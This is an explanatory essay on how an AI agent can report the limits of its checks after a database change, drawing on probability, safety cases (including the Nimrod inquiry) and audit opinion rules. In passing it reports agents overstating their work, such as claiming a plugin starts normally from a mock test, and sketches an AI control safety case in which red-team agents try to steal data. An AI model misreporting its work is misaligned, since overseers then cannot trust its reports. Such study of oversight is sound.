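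### When the risks are linked

The totals of 21% and 11% assume that the systems break independently of one another. Without that assumption, the chance of some harm before the checks could be anywhere from 10%, if the other two systems break only when the application does, to 23%, if no two systems ever break together.

A link between systems also changes how much a clean check should reassure the reader. Suppose the new phone format can break the delivery firm's software only if it also breaks the support application. The clean test of the application would then lower the delivery firm's estimated risk from 8% to 0.9%, even though nobody had contacted the firm. An agent would need a good reason to assume such a link, such as knowing that both programs use the same library to read phone numbers.

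A clean result in one place can also make a fault elsewhere more likely. A wreck lies in only one place, so each unsuccessful search makes the remaining areas more likely to contain it. Similarly, if a customer complains that the change has broken something, the clean results for the application and the export make it more likely that the fault lies with the delivery firm.

Checks of the same system can also share weaknesses. Wahlström and colleagues combined independent surveys by multiplying their chances of missing the parasite. By the same method, two independent checks that each catch half of all problems together catch 75%. If both have the same blind spot, they still catch only 50%. Stone and colleagues put the chance of hearing at least one of the two beacons at 92% if the beacons survived a crash independently and 72% if they always survived or failed together. Running an export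 twice on the same copy of a database is much closer to the second case.

### The rule of three

Some checks consist of many similar trials, such as converting a sample of phone numbers and inspecting each one. If the true failure rate is q, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the rule of three: after n random, independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Sixty clean trials are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of 5%, or 2,000 bad numbers in a table of 40,000 customers.

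*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the rule for samples larger than 30 and warns that seeing no adverse events doesn't show that a treatment causes none. It also tells researchers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If the agent's inspection would catch only half the bad numbers, the bound for 60 trials doubles to about 10%.

The bound is an upper limit, and the actual failure rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, cautions that using the rule to assign frequencies can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. It also notes that the rule applies to subgroups, which matters when a sample contains few difficult cases. If only six of the 60 phone numbers were foreign, that subgroup is too small for the shortcut, and by the exact calculation the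 failure rate among foreign numbers could be as high as 39%.

The tapeworm surveys show how much uncertainty can remain after a clean sample. Wahlström and colleagues estimated a 0.99 probability that Sweden was free of the parasite at the end of 2009, on the stated assumption that an established infection would affect at least 1% of foxes. A perfect test of 300 random foxes would have a 95% chance of detecting an infection that affected 1% of foxes, but only a 26% chance if it affected 0.1%. The researchers calculated that their 0.99 would fall to 0.54 if they assumed a rate of 0.05%.

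The parasite then turned up in a Swedish fox shot in 2010. Miller, Olsson and colleagues (2016) report in *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden* that a national survey found it in three of 2,985 foxes, about 0.1%. The parasite may have arrived or spread after 2009, so this doesn't refute the earlier calculation. But anyone who remembered "99% free" and forgot the condition was far too confident.

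The rule of three fails when the agent chooses what to examine, because the sample is no longer random. The first 60 rows of a customer table may all belong to the company's earliest customers, who have domestic phone numbers. The agent might find no failures in those rows even if every foreign number further down was wrong.

Miller and colleagues show how strongly the choice of sample can affect the result. They collected 714 samples of fox droppings near fields where the voles that carry the parasite were likely to live, and 41 were positive. In one region with no previously known infection, 18 of 80 were positive. These rates aren't directly comparable with the national survey of foxes, because one fox can leave many droppings. But all of the positive samples came from eight of the 57 collection sites, so someone who visited only the other 49 would have found none.

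Deliberately choosing the sample can also make a check stronger. An agent that checks the 60 strangest phone numbers and finds no failures probably has better evidence than 60 random rows would give, but the 3/n bound no longer applies. The report should therefore say how the agent picked its sample. It should also not count repetitions as separate trials, because 60 runs of the same export on the same data give little more evidence than one run.

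### When nobody knows p or s

Agents and users rarely know either number. An agent that printed "11% risk of harm" would be presenting guesses as a measurement, and those guesses would probably be too favorable to its own work. Stone and colleagues capped their own estimates at 90% because estimates from sensor operators and manufacturers had tended to be optimistic in past searches.

Readers can draw some conclusions without numerical estimates. If s is zero, a clean result adds no reassurance, whatever p is. Remaining risk rises with p and falls with s, so if one area was at least as risky as another to begin with and had a weaker check, it is now the riskier of the two. For example, the export had some check and the delivery firm had none, so anyone who thinks the firm was at least as likely to have trouble can conclude that it is now the bigger worry.

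Comparing the delivery firm with the application requires rough ranges, not just an ordering, because the application started with the higher risk but had the stronger check. Suppose p for the application is between 5% and 20% and s is between 0.8 and 0.95. Its remaining risk is then between 0.3% and 4.8%. If the delivery firm's risk is between 5% and 15%, it is higher in every case. If we add the export, with p from 2% to 10% and s from 0.3 to 0.7, the total risk could be anywhere from 6% to 25%. That range is too wide to be worth printing, but the advice to call the delivery firm before running more tests on the application holds across all these ranges.

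The starting guess matters most where the checks are weak. Wahlström and colleagues lowered their starting guess for the probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.2. This did not change the results for the end of 2009, because years of good surveillance had outweighed the guess. In Norway's earlier years, when surveillance was weak, the probability of freedom from infection rose from 0.47–0.66 to 0.74–0.81 with the same change.

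The agent knows which tests it ran and what kinds of fault they could reveal, which is most of what anyone needs to judge s, but the user is more likely to know that the delivery firm's software broke twice last year, which bears on p. So the agent can leave out the percentages and write that the export test would catch a crash or a wrongly formatted number, but would not reveal that a spreadsheet rejects the file.

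## How do safety engineers state what an argument assumes?

To explain what a test would and would not reveal, an author has to connect the test to a particular claim. Safety engineers do this in an assurance case, often called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In Britain, nuclear operators write safety cases for their regulator, and the armed forces need them for their aircraft.

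The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 sets out the minimum contents of an assurance case, which include claims, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. An agent doesn't need to write a full safety case for a small task such as converting phone numbers. But agents' reports often mix things that engineers separate, such as what the author assumed and what nobody has investigated yet.

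### A safety argument for the database change

Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines six main elements. Here they are for the invented database example:

| Element | What it holds | In the database case |
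|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | Migration 14 is safe for everyone who relies on the customer table |
| Strategy | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argue separately for each system that reads the table |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The log of the support application's 212 tests |
| Context | Information or limits that apply to a claim | "Safe" means that nobody loses data or misses a message |
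| Assumption | A statement deliberately left without support | The access list names every system that reads the table |
| Justification | Why the author accepts a claim or strategy | The change affects only phone numbers, so it can harm people only through systems that read them |

The strategy divides the main goal into three smaller ones: the support application still works, the finance team can use the nightly export, and the delivery firm can still text customers. The test log supports the first. The second contains two claims that need separate evidence. The sample file shows that the export writes numbers in the new format, but there is no evidence that the finance team's spreadsheets accept them.

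Safety engineers draw a hollow diamond under a goal they have deliberately left without an argument, to mark it as undeveloped. The claim about the spreadsheets would get one. The equivalent in a final report is a statement that the argument is missing.

GSN also separates evidence from the claim it supports. A solution only refers to a piece of evidence, such as a test log, and the goal above it states what that evidence is supposed to establish. The agent that tested a plugin with a mock client told the user the plugin should start normally. In GSN, the agent would have had to put "startup log, mock client, 19 ms" under the goal "the plugin starts in OpenCode", and a reader could have seen that the log didn't match the goal.

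A goal may not support itself, even through a chain of other goals. This rules out using an agent's own completion message as evidence that it completed the task.

The justification in the table is open to dispute, because a migration can also lock a database table while it runs and stop staff from working. That is a good reason to write it down. The main benefit of GSN, according to SCSC, is that people understand the argument better and can debate it better, though an argument written in GSN can still be false.

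### Three places for the delivery firm

The agent can't see the delivery firm's systems, and the author of a GSN argument could handle this in three ways.

One option is to state the assumption "The delivery firm's systems accept international format." The main goal still covers the firm and its customers, but it holds only if this untested assumption is true. Because the argument looks finished, a reader in a hurry may overlook this and take the main goal as established.

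The author could instead use context to limit the claim to systems that the company runs itself. The claim would then be true even if every delivery text failed the next morning. This is the easiest way to deal with a gap, because it makes the claim less likely to be false without anyone doing more work. It is reasonable if somebody else is responsible for the excluded part and the reader knows who. Otherwise, the argument leaves out the customer waiting for a delivery.

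The third option is to add the goal "The delivery firm can still text customers" and mark it as undeveloped with a diamond underneath. The main goal still covers the firm, and the diamond shows that the argument about the firm is incomplete. A reader can't reasonably conclude that the change is safe for everyone, but can see which piece of work is missing.

For the delivery firm, the undeveloped goal is the best choice, because customers could be harmed and someone could find out by testing one record. The sample report in the first section uses one. An assumption better suits something the agent has reason to believe, such as that this morning's copy of the database has the same structure as the live one.

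The three are easy to confuse in prose, though a reader would respond differently to each. For example, "This assumes that external systems are out of scope" could mean that the agent expects those systems to work, that it makes no claim about them, or that it ran out of time to check them.

An assumption or context attached to a goal also applies to everything below that goal, and SCSC doesn't require authors to repeat it there. This keeps a diagram tidy, but if the user sends the finance team only the paragraph about the export, the team won't see the report's opening assumption about the copy. An agent should therefore repeat an assumption wherever a reader is likely to need it.

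Reusing an argument carries a similar risk. A company that often changes its databases could write one argument, known in GSN as a pattern, with blanks for the table and the systems that read it. The pattern's description should state when it applies and which assumptions still need confirmation. An agent that fills in a standard report has to check that the standard assumptions fit the case, because the access list may include every reader of one database but miss half the readers of another.

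In one of the GSN standard's examples, the strategy is to argue that engineers have eliminated all hazards. The context is "all identified system hazards", and the assumption is that all credible hazards have been identified. Even if the engineers work through the whole list of identified hazards, the argument still depends on that list being complete. The database case likewise depends on its access list being complete.

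### Assumptions that another party must confirm

Some assumptions are outside the author's control but within somebody else's. GSN has a mark for a claim that a separate argument will support, under a contract still to be specified. The company could put this mark on the claim about the delivery firm. If the firm then made its own argument, the company could cite a claim from that argument in its case, but would have to repeat the wording exactly. For example, it could not restate "one test record went through" as "the firm supports the new format".

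The car industry has a fuller procedure in ISO 26262, its safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The standard allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", a part designed before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. The supplier has to make assumptions about the vehicle and state them. The integrator, the company that builds the part into a vehicle, must then confirm that the assumptions hold for that vehicle.

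Suppose a supplier makes a chip for controlling brakes. The supplier assumes that a separate circuit in the car will cut the chip's power within 50 milliseconds of a fault signal, tests the chip on that assumption, and states it in the chip's documents. A carmaker buys the chip and finds that its circuit takes 80 milliseconds. The chip may work as described, but its safety argument doesn't apply to this car. Somebody has to change the circuit or the chip, or show that 80 milliseconds is still safe.

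An agent is often in the supplier's position. It can test the systems it has access to and state what it assumes about the others, while the company that uses it can contact the delivery firm. A carmaker that follows ISO 26262 knows it has to validate the supplier's assumptions, but an agent's user may not realise that the agent's assumptions still need to be confirmed. The agent therefore has to ask for that confirmation explicitly in its report.

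It also matters when an assumption is checked. A carmaker can check the circuit before it sells the car. In the database example, the agent had already changed the live table when it wrote its report, so the company had only until the next morning to find out whether the assumption was true. If a false assumption would cause serious harm, the agent should state it and wait for confirmation before acting.

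### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan after leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, described the accident in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) as the biggest loss of British service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War.

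*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the inquiry's report, examined how the Nimrod's safety case had failed. Work on the safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, produced the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod produced the third. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. The two figures overlap because some hazards were in both groups, including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot pipe.

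The review found that at the 2004 handover meetings, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly, and that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. For many of these hazards, its reports contained only a vague recommendation that "further work" was required.

The ministry's team could have found the gaps by reading those reports carefully, but did not. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of them. The ministry's team then assessed the outstanding risks itself, on a basis the review calls manifestly inadequate, and rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". The review criticised all three organisations and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009),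 BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, and apologised.

An agent's report can go wrong much as the handover did. The detailed reports recorded the gaps, as an agent's trajectory does, but the people who presented the work left them out. Marking a hazard as open didn't help because nobody acted on the mark. When the ministry's team changed H73 from open to tolerable, the record no longer showed the gap, although the danger remained. An agent could do the same in a follow-up message by calling the delivery firm "low risk" without any new information.

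Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The review considered an overflow during air-to-air refuelling the most likely source of the fuel, and British Aerospace had fitted the permanent refuelling system only in about 1989. Most of the 30 years therefore came before the aircraft had the design that probably caused the fire, which made the record weaker evidence than it seemed. A scope-qualified report would have shown this by stating which version of the aircraft the record covered and under what conditions.

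The review recommended renaming the "safety case" the "risk case". *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), by the UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA), reports that the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, but rejected the new name. British regulators still teach the Nimrod safety case as a warning. ONR, the nuclear regulator, covers the case's shortcomings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors, and the military's manual on air system safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, covers them in a chapter on common pitfalls.

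### Reasons the argument might fail

The Nimrod case points to a general objection to safety cases, that they invite confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is and give less thought to evidence that it isn't. A neat diagram can make this worse, because a goal with a test log underneath looks settled. The same objection applies to agents that write their own final reports.

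SCSC recommends that people review an argument critically whenever they write, approve or update it, preferably by arguing against it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a more rigorous kind of assurance case, makes the search for objections part of the method. People writing a case look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. They can develop a defeater into a counter-case, an argument against the original claim. They record the defeaters they have answered in the finished case.

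For the database change, one defeater is that the test copy might never have received the migration. The agent can check this by looking up the copy's version. Another is that the 212 tests might use only domestic phone numbers. If so, the agent has to add tests or narrow its claim. A third is that the delivery firm's software might reject the plus sign at the start of an international number, and the agent has no way to find out.

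The third defeater stays in the case as a residual doubt. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which uses logic programming to analyse such cases, treats residual doubts as a separate perspective alongside the positive and negative ones, so a doubt about the delivery firm stays visible even when the evidence about the support application is strong. Someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

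Assurance 2.0 also has side claims, which give additional reasons or assumptions for a step in the argument. For example, a writer would attach the side claim "the access list names every reader" to the step from "each listed system works" to "the change is safe for everyone". If the list proved incomplete, a reader could then see that they should give up the claim about everyone but keep the results for the listed systems.

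*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts residual doubts by where they come from. It takes three categories from Bloomfield and Rushby and describes a further one for outside conditions. Applied to the database, they would be:

- Deductiveness doubt is about the logic. Each system might work on its own, yet staff might no longer be able to match a customer in the application with the same customer in the finance file.
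- Evidential doubt is about the quality of the evidence, such as whether the 212 tests include enough foreign numbers.
- Interior doubt is about a step that is logically valid but unsound in this setting. The argument might rely on the rule that whatever works on a copy works on the live database, which could be false when hundreds of people are using the live one.
- Contextual doubt is about conditions that the developer doesn't control. The delivery firm might update its software next week.

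The categories are useful because they call for different responses. More tests could reduce the evidential doubt, but not the doubt about next week's update. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that monitoring a system in use is one way to manage doubts about its environment. For example, the company could count failed delivery texts for a few weeks.

Searching for defeaters is a sensible but partial answer to the objection about bias. *Assurance 2.0* says that recording the answered defeaters helps to establish that a case is sound and "indefeasible". That claim is too strong for an agent's report, because the record shows which objections somebody raised, and a biased author may raise only the ones that are easy to answer.

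It would help if someone else searched for reasons why a report might be wrong, provided that they actually did it. QinetiQ had that role for the Nimrod and did not read the reports. A second agent could do this for the first agent's report, and there would often be evidence for it to find, as in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. The report should include the second agent's objections and the answers to them, as well as any objections that nobody could answer.

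### Safety cases for AI systems

AI researchers have begun to adapt safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate "nascent" and defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context is harder to define for a general-purpose model than for a brake chip, because customers may use the same model to write letters or to alter a live database.

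One way around this is to argue about a single, narrow use. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that a hypothetical agent used inside an AI company won't leak sensitive information. The evidence would come from a red team, which plays the attacker by building versions of the agent that deliberately try to steal data in a simulation of the company's environment. The researchers would then see whether the safeguards stop these versions.

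The argument depends on three claims: that the red team has brought out the model's full ability to steal data, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the developers estimate the real risk cautiously from the test results. The second claim is a larger version of the database agent's assumption that the copy matches the live database. In the sketch it appears as a claim that needs support, so a reader can ask for evidence. If it had been listed as an assumption instead, the case would have looked more complete without any more evidence.

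OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) concerns model training, which happens before customers can use the model. A safety case for training needs its own assumptions. For example, it might assume that a model in training cannot reach outside networks, which the developer is well placed to test.

Once a model is on sale, its developer is more like the chip supplier. Suppose the developer's safety case assumes that a person reviews an agent's actions before they take effect. The developer can build a review screen but can't make anyone read it. The programmers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work, so the assumption would probably be false in many workplaces. Only the company that uses the agent can find out whether the assumption holds there, and to do so it has to know that the developer's argument depends on it.

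## How do auditors qualify an opinion when evidence is missing?

An auditor usually has to report on a company's accounts by a deadline, even if the auditor never gets some of the evidence, whereas a safety engineer can leave a gap in an argument open until somebody fills it. *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* gives a rule for what the auditor should write in that case. It is published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt.

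Auditors normally give the opinion that a company's accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" its finances. An error is material if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. An auditor who can't give this opinion must give one of three modified opinions.

### The decision rule

The choice of opinion depends partly on whether the auditor found a material misstatement or couldn't get enough evidence to rule one out. Auditors call the second problem a scope limitation.

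The type of opinion also depends on how much of the accounts the problem could affect. The IAASB calls effects pervasive if they go beyond particular items in the accounts, or if those items make up a substantial proportion of the whole. A fault in a disclosure can also be pervasive if readers need that disclosure to understand the accounts. The auditor judges whether any of these conditions is met.

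| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a misstatement | Qualified opinion: the accounts present fairly "except for the effects of" the matter | Adverse opinion: the accounts "do not present fairly" the company's finances |
| The auditor couldn't get the evidence | Qualified opinion: the accounts present fairly "except for the possible effects of" the matter | Disclaimer of opinion: "We do not express an opinion" |

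The two qualified opinions differ by the word "possible", which auditors include when they can't rule out an error and omit when they know of one.

Two of the model reports in ISA 705 show how the auditor's opinion depends on how much of the accounts the missing evidence affects. In one, a group of companies owns part of a foreign business, and the auditor can't get access to that business's financial information, managers or auditors, so the auditor gives a qualified opinion. In the other, the auditor has similar trouble with a joint venture, but the venture makes up over 90% of the group's net assets, so the auditor disclaims an opinion. That report opens with "We were engaged to audit" instead of "We have audited".

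An auditor who can't carry out a particular check has a scope limitation only if no other check can provide the evidence. For example, an auditor who missed the year-end stock count may be able to count the stock later and work backwards through the sales and purchase records. If the company's managers are blocking a check, the auditor must ask them to stop. If they refuse, the auditor informs the people who oversee them and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor resigns or, where that isn't possible, disclaims an opinion.

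Other rules stop auditors from softening the message. An auditor can't write that the accounts are fair "subject to" some matter, because the IAASB considers the phrase not clear or forceful enough. The auditor must also explain in a separate section why the evidence was missing. An auditor who disclaims an opinion must still describe any errors found elsewhere. The same report can't include a clean opinion on one part of the accounts, because that would contradict the disclaimer on the whole.

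### Three levels of assurance

An audit is meant to give reasonable assurance, which means the auditor has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. Clients can also pay for less assurance. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on matters other than past financial results, such as whether a company has complied with a law. It defines two levels of assurance, and auditors word their conclusions differently for each.

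With reasonable assurance, the practitioner states positively that, in their opinion, the company has complied with the law in all material respects. With limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong and writes that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the company has not complied.

A conclusion in the negative form is only as reliable as the search behind it, since someone who looked at nothing could truthfully write the same sentence. The IAASB therefore requires limited assurance to be "meaningful", which means it should raise readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. The report also has to summarise the work and state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a full engagement. The practitioner may name some of the usual procedures they did not perform.

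In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner gives no assurance. Under the IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the client and the practitioner agree on a list of procedures, the practitioner carries them out, and the report describes each procedure and its findings. Readers draw their own conclusions from the findings, which must be facts that another practitioner could reproduce by following the same steps.

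In one of the model reports, the practitioner obtains a list of 125 contracts and identifies 37 worth more than $25,000. The practitioner compares these with the bidding records and finds that all but one, a $65,000 contract, went out to at least three approved bidders. Managers say the exception was due to an emergency, and the practitioner reports their explanation without endorsing it. The practitioner does not say whether the company's purchasing is sound.

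The IAASB also advises practitioners on which verbs to use. "Compare", "inspect", "recalculate" and "observe" may be acceptable, while "certify", "verify" and "ensure" may mislead because they imply assurance. "Test" and "examine" are too vague unless the practitioner also describes what they did. By this standard, an agent should replace "I verified the export" with "I ran the export once and compared every phone number in the file with the international format".

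These rules have changed little recently. The IAASB's *Narrow Scope Amendments to the ISQMs, ISAs, and ISRE 2400 (Revised)* (2025) follow from new definitions of listed and public interest entities. The IAASB's (2026) changes to ISAE 3000 and ISRS 4400 concern only the use of experts and apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Some countries have their own editions of ISA 705. Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes *ISA (UK) 705* (2025), and Ireland's IAASA publishes *ISA (Ireland) 705*, which has a May 2026 revision for financial periods starting on or after 15 December 2026.

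### Leaving out a subcontractor and handing over a duty

Companies that rely on an outside provider, such as a payroll firm or a cloud host, usually can't inspect it themselves. The provider can hire an auditor to report on its controls, meaning the procedures and technical safeguards meant to prevent errors and breaches. The IAASB's *ISAE 3402, Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022) covers controls that matter for customers' financial statements. SOC 2, an American framework, covers matters such as the security and availability of the provider's systems.

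Many providers depend on subcontractors. The auditor can either examine a subcontractor's relevant controls too (the inclusive method) or leave them out (the carve-out method). Under the carve-out method, for example, an auditor might examine a software company's controls but not those of the data centre that runs the software. A customer who wants assurance about the data centre then has to get it elsewhere, perhaps from the data centre's own report.

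A carve-out differs from a scope limitation because the provider and the auditor agree on it before the work starts. The auditor isn't missing any evidence required for the opinion, so the opinion can be clean. The risk is that a careless reader may see a clean opinion and not notice that it excludes the riskiest part of the service. Limiting a safety argument to systems that the company runs itself creates the same risk.

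Reports on service providers also list controls that customers must operate themselves. Suppose a provider protects customers' files with passwords but relies on each customer to delete the accounts of employees who leave. If a customer leaves an account open, the former employee could still read its files, even though every control at the provider works as described.

For example, ANS (2025), which manages IT systems for other companies, confirmed that it had suitably designed its controls to meet its commitments to customers between 1 August 2024 and 31 July 2025, provided that those controls operated effectively and that its subcontractor and customers applied the controls ANS had assumed they would. ANS's own management made this statement "to the best of our knowledge and belief". A SOC 2 report includes both a management statement of this kind and an independent auditor's opinion.

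An agent's report on the customer database could use both devices by leaving out the delivery firm and making the finance team responsible for trying its spreadsheets. But an agent's user may first learn of a duty from the final report, whereas a provider's customers have usually signed a contract. The IAASB deals with a similar problem in agreed-upon procedures by requiring the client to acknowledge in advance that the procedures suit the purpose of the engagement. An agent could ask before the migration, "I can't test the delivery firm. Will you ask them to try one record first?"

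### The database report under these rules

When the agent wrote its report at 15:10, it couldn't honestly have said that everything worked except for the delivery firm. The scheduled export hadn't run, and nobody had tried the finance team's spreadsheets. Suppose that by the next morning the export has run on the live database and the finance team has loaded the file without trouble. The delivery firm is now the only known gap, and the agent could write:

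> Except for possible effects on the delivery firm, the new phone format works in the systems on the database's access list. I could not check the delivery firm's systems because I have no access to them. If those systems reject the format, customers may not get a text before a delivery.

Before writing this, the agent should look for other evidence. If some customers' numbers were already in international format before the migration, the company's records might show whether those customers had been getting their texts. Good records could make the exception unnecessary. The agent also shouldn't report unfinished work as a scope limitation. If it has access to the finance team's spreadsheets, it should open them.

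A gap deserves an exception only if it is material, meaning it could change the user's decision. If the agent couldn't check an old test page that nobody uses, the user's decision would probably be the same, so that gap isn't material. If the report qualified its conclusion for every such page, readers would be more likely to miss the exception about the delivery firm.

It is harder to say when a gap is pervasive. That depends on how much of what the user relies on could be wrong. The gap is limited if the company uses the table mainly for support calls. But if it keeps the table almost entirely so that the delivery firm can text customers, the gap is pervasive, like the joint venture with 90% of the assets. The share of remaining risk is a poor measure, because once an agent has checked everything else well, most of that risk will always lie in the part it couldn't check, and almost any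 gap would count as pervasive. So although the delivery firm was involved in about 70% of the harmful cases that remained after the checks in the invented figures used earlier, that alone doesn't call for a disclaimer.

The agent should also decline to give a conclusion if it can't tell where the effects would end. This would happen if it couldn't read the access list and so didn't know which systems used the table:

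> I can't say whether this change is safe for the systems that use the table, because I could not read the list of those systems. The 212 tests for the support application passed on a copy of the database.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion on a set of accounts can't also give a clean opinion on one part of them. That rule is too strict for an agent, because the user may need to know that the support application passed its tests. The IAASB allows separate conclusions in ISAE 3000 engagements that cover several aspects of a subject. But the rule addresses a concern that still applies to agents, which is that a long list of successes can make the refusal to give an overall conclusion look like a formality. The agent should put that refusal first and report the test result as a finding, without adding that the application is safe.

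If the agent has found actual harm, it should drop the word "possible". "Except for the monthly call report, which now fails" describes a known and limited fault. If the new format has broken most of the systems that read the table, the agent should say plainly that the change isn't safe, even if it also couldn't check the delivery firm.

Sometimes the agent should only list what it did. This suits a user who has specified the checks and can judge the results, such as a database administrator who already knows about the delivery firm:

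| Procedure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Run the 212 automatic tests for version 3.2 of the support application on this morning's copy, with migration 14 applied | All 212 passed |
| Run version 1.8 of the nightly export once on the same copy and compare each phone number in the file with the international format | The export finished, and every number matched |
| Read the access list and identify logins that belong to other companies | One login, in the delivery firm's name |

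A plain list is unsuitable if the user is relying on the agent to decide which checks matter. The IAASB tells practitioners to refuse an engagement if they know the procedures are inappropriate for its purpose, for example because someone chose them to bias the reader. If a manager asks an agent to run the 212 tests "to make sure no customer is affected", the agent should say that those tests can't establish this, because just following the instructions could mislead the manager.

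### An agent is closer to management than to an auditor

The audit analogy has a serious flaw because the agent reports on its own work. An assurance engagement involves at least three parties: someone responsible for the subject, a practitioner who examines it and people who will use the report. The IAASB doesn't allow the practitioner to be the responsible party. The agent in the example changed the database, checked its own change and wrote the report, so it is in the position of a company's managers. Its report is closer to ANS's statement than to the accompanying auditor's opinion.

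Under their rules, auditors ask managers for written representations, including one that the managers have handed over all the relevant information they know of. The auditors then compare these representations with other evidence and consider whether the managers were in a position to know. If a representation seems unreliable, the auditors have to work out how that affects their conclusion. A user can read an agent's final report in the same way. The user would need a log to support "all tests passed", and for "nothing else reads this table" would also need some reason to think that the agent could know.

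A second agent could act as the auditor if it hadn't worked on the change and could check the records itself, instead of relying on what the first agent passes on. Even then, it may not be fully independent if both agents are copies of one model, because they may miss the same problems. Human auditors aren't fully independent either, because the companies they audit usually pay them.

The engagement partner or the firm signs an audit report, and a bad audit can lead to lawsuits, fines or the loss of a licence. An AI agent has no licence to lose, and any penalty for its mistakes falls on the people or companies behind it. ISAE 3000 also requires practitioners to respond if they learn after signing of a fact that might have changed the report. An agent's session has often ended by the time a problem, such as a missed delivery, comes to light.

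The most important difference between auditors and agents is probably that an auditor who writes "except for" is required to have gathered sufficient evidence for everything else in the accounts. Readers of an agent's report have no such guarantee, as the unfinished file reviews in OverclaimBench show. An agent that uses the auditor's phrase without doing that work makes its report more misleading.

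The same problem arises with subagents. When practitioners rely on an outside expert, they have to assess the expert's competence and objectivity, agree on the scope of the work and judge whether the result is adequate. Under IAASB changes that take effect in December 2026, they may not use the work if the expert lacks the necessary competence or if they can't reduce threats to the expert's objectivity to an acceptable level. They also remain fully responsible for their conclusions. An agent that repeats a subagent's claim usually hasn't taken any of these steps.

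### Which conventions an agent can use

Agreed-upon procedures transfer best to AI agents because they depend least on who is reporting. The international ethics code for accountants has no independence requirement for them, although a law or contract may add one. The practitioner gives no opinion, and someone else can repeat each step. An agent can meet most of these conditions if it keeps a log and describes its actions precisely. It can also follow the IAASB's suggestion to name any agreed procedure it changed or couldn't perform and explain why.

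An AI agent can follow several of the auditing rules for scope limitations even if it isn't independent of what it reports on. It can ask for access before it reports a gap, look for other evidence, and give the reason if it finds none. It can use "possible effects" only for harm it hasn't been able to rule out. It can state the exception in the same sentence as the conclusion instead of in a note at the end, and it can decline to give a conclusion when the gap is too large.

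Auditors' levels of assurance don't suit AI agents' reports well. "Reasonable assurance" refers to a body of professional standards, so an agent that used the phrase would be claiming a status it doesn't have. "Nothing has come to my attention" is slightly better if the agent lists its checks right beside it, but then most of the information is in the list.

"Except for" needs care even when the agent has worked hard, because the phrase covers everything the writer doesn't exclude. An auditor's claim is limited to a defined set of accounts, but "The change is safe except for the delivery firm" covers every other use of the table, including any that the agent doesn't know about. The sample wording above avoids this by limiting the claim to systems on the access list. The IAASB acknowledges that practitioners giving limited assurance may be unable to list every procedure they left out, because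 they don't need to understand the subject as fully as they would for reasonable assurance. An agent that knows a company only through its access list may have the same difficulty.

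## Can an agent disclose a gap it does not know about?

An agent can't name a gap it doesn't know about, but it can word its report so that such a gap doesn't make the report false. It can also describe how it looked for affected systems and people, so that a reader who knows the company may see what that search would have missed.

### Four states

When an agent writes its final report, anything its change might affect is in one of four states. In the invented database example, they look like this:

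| State | Example | What the report can include |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | The support application | The check and its result |
| Known but unchecked | Tonight's scheduled export | The gap and an offer to close it |
| Known but unobservable | The delivery firm's systems | The gap, the reason for it and who could close it |
| Never considered | A copy of the table that somebody in marketing makes by hand every month | Nothing |

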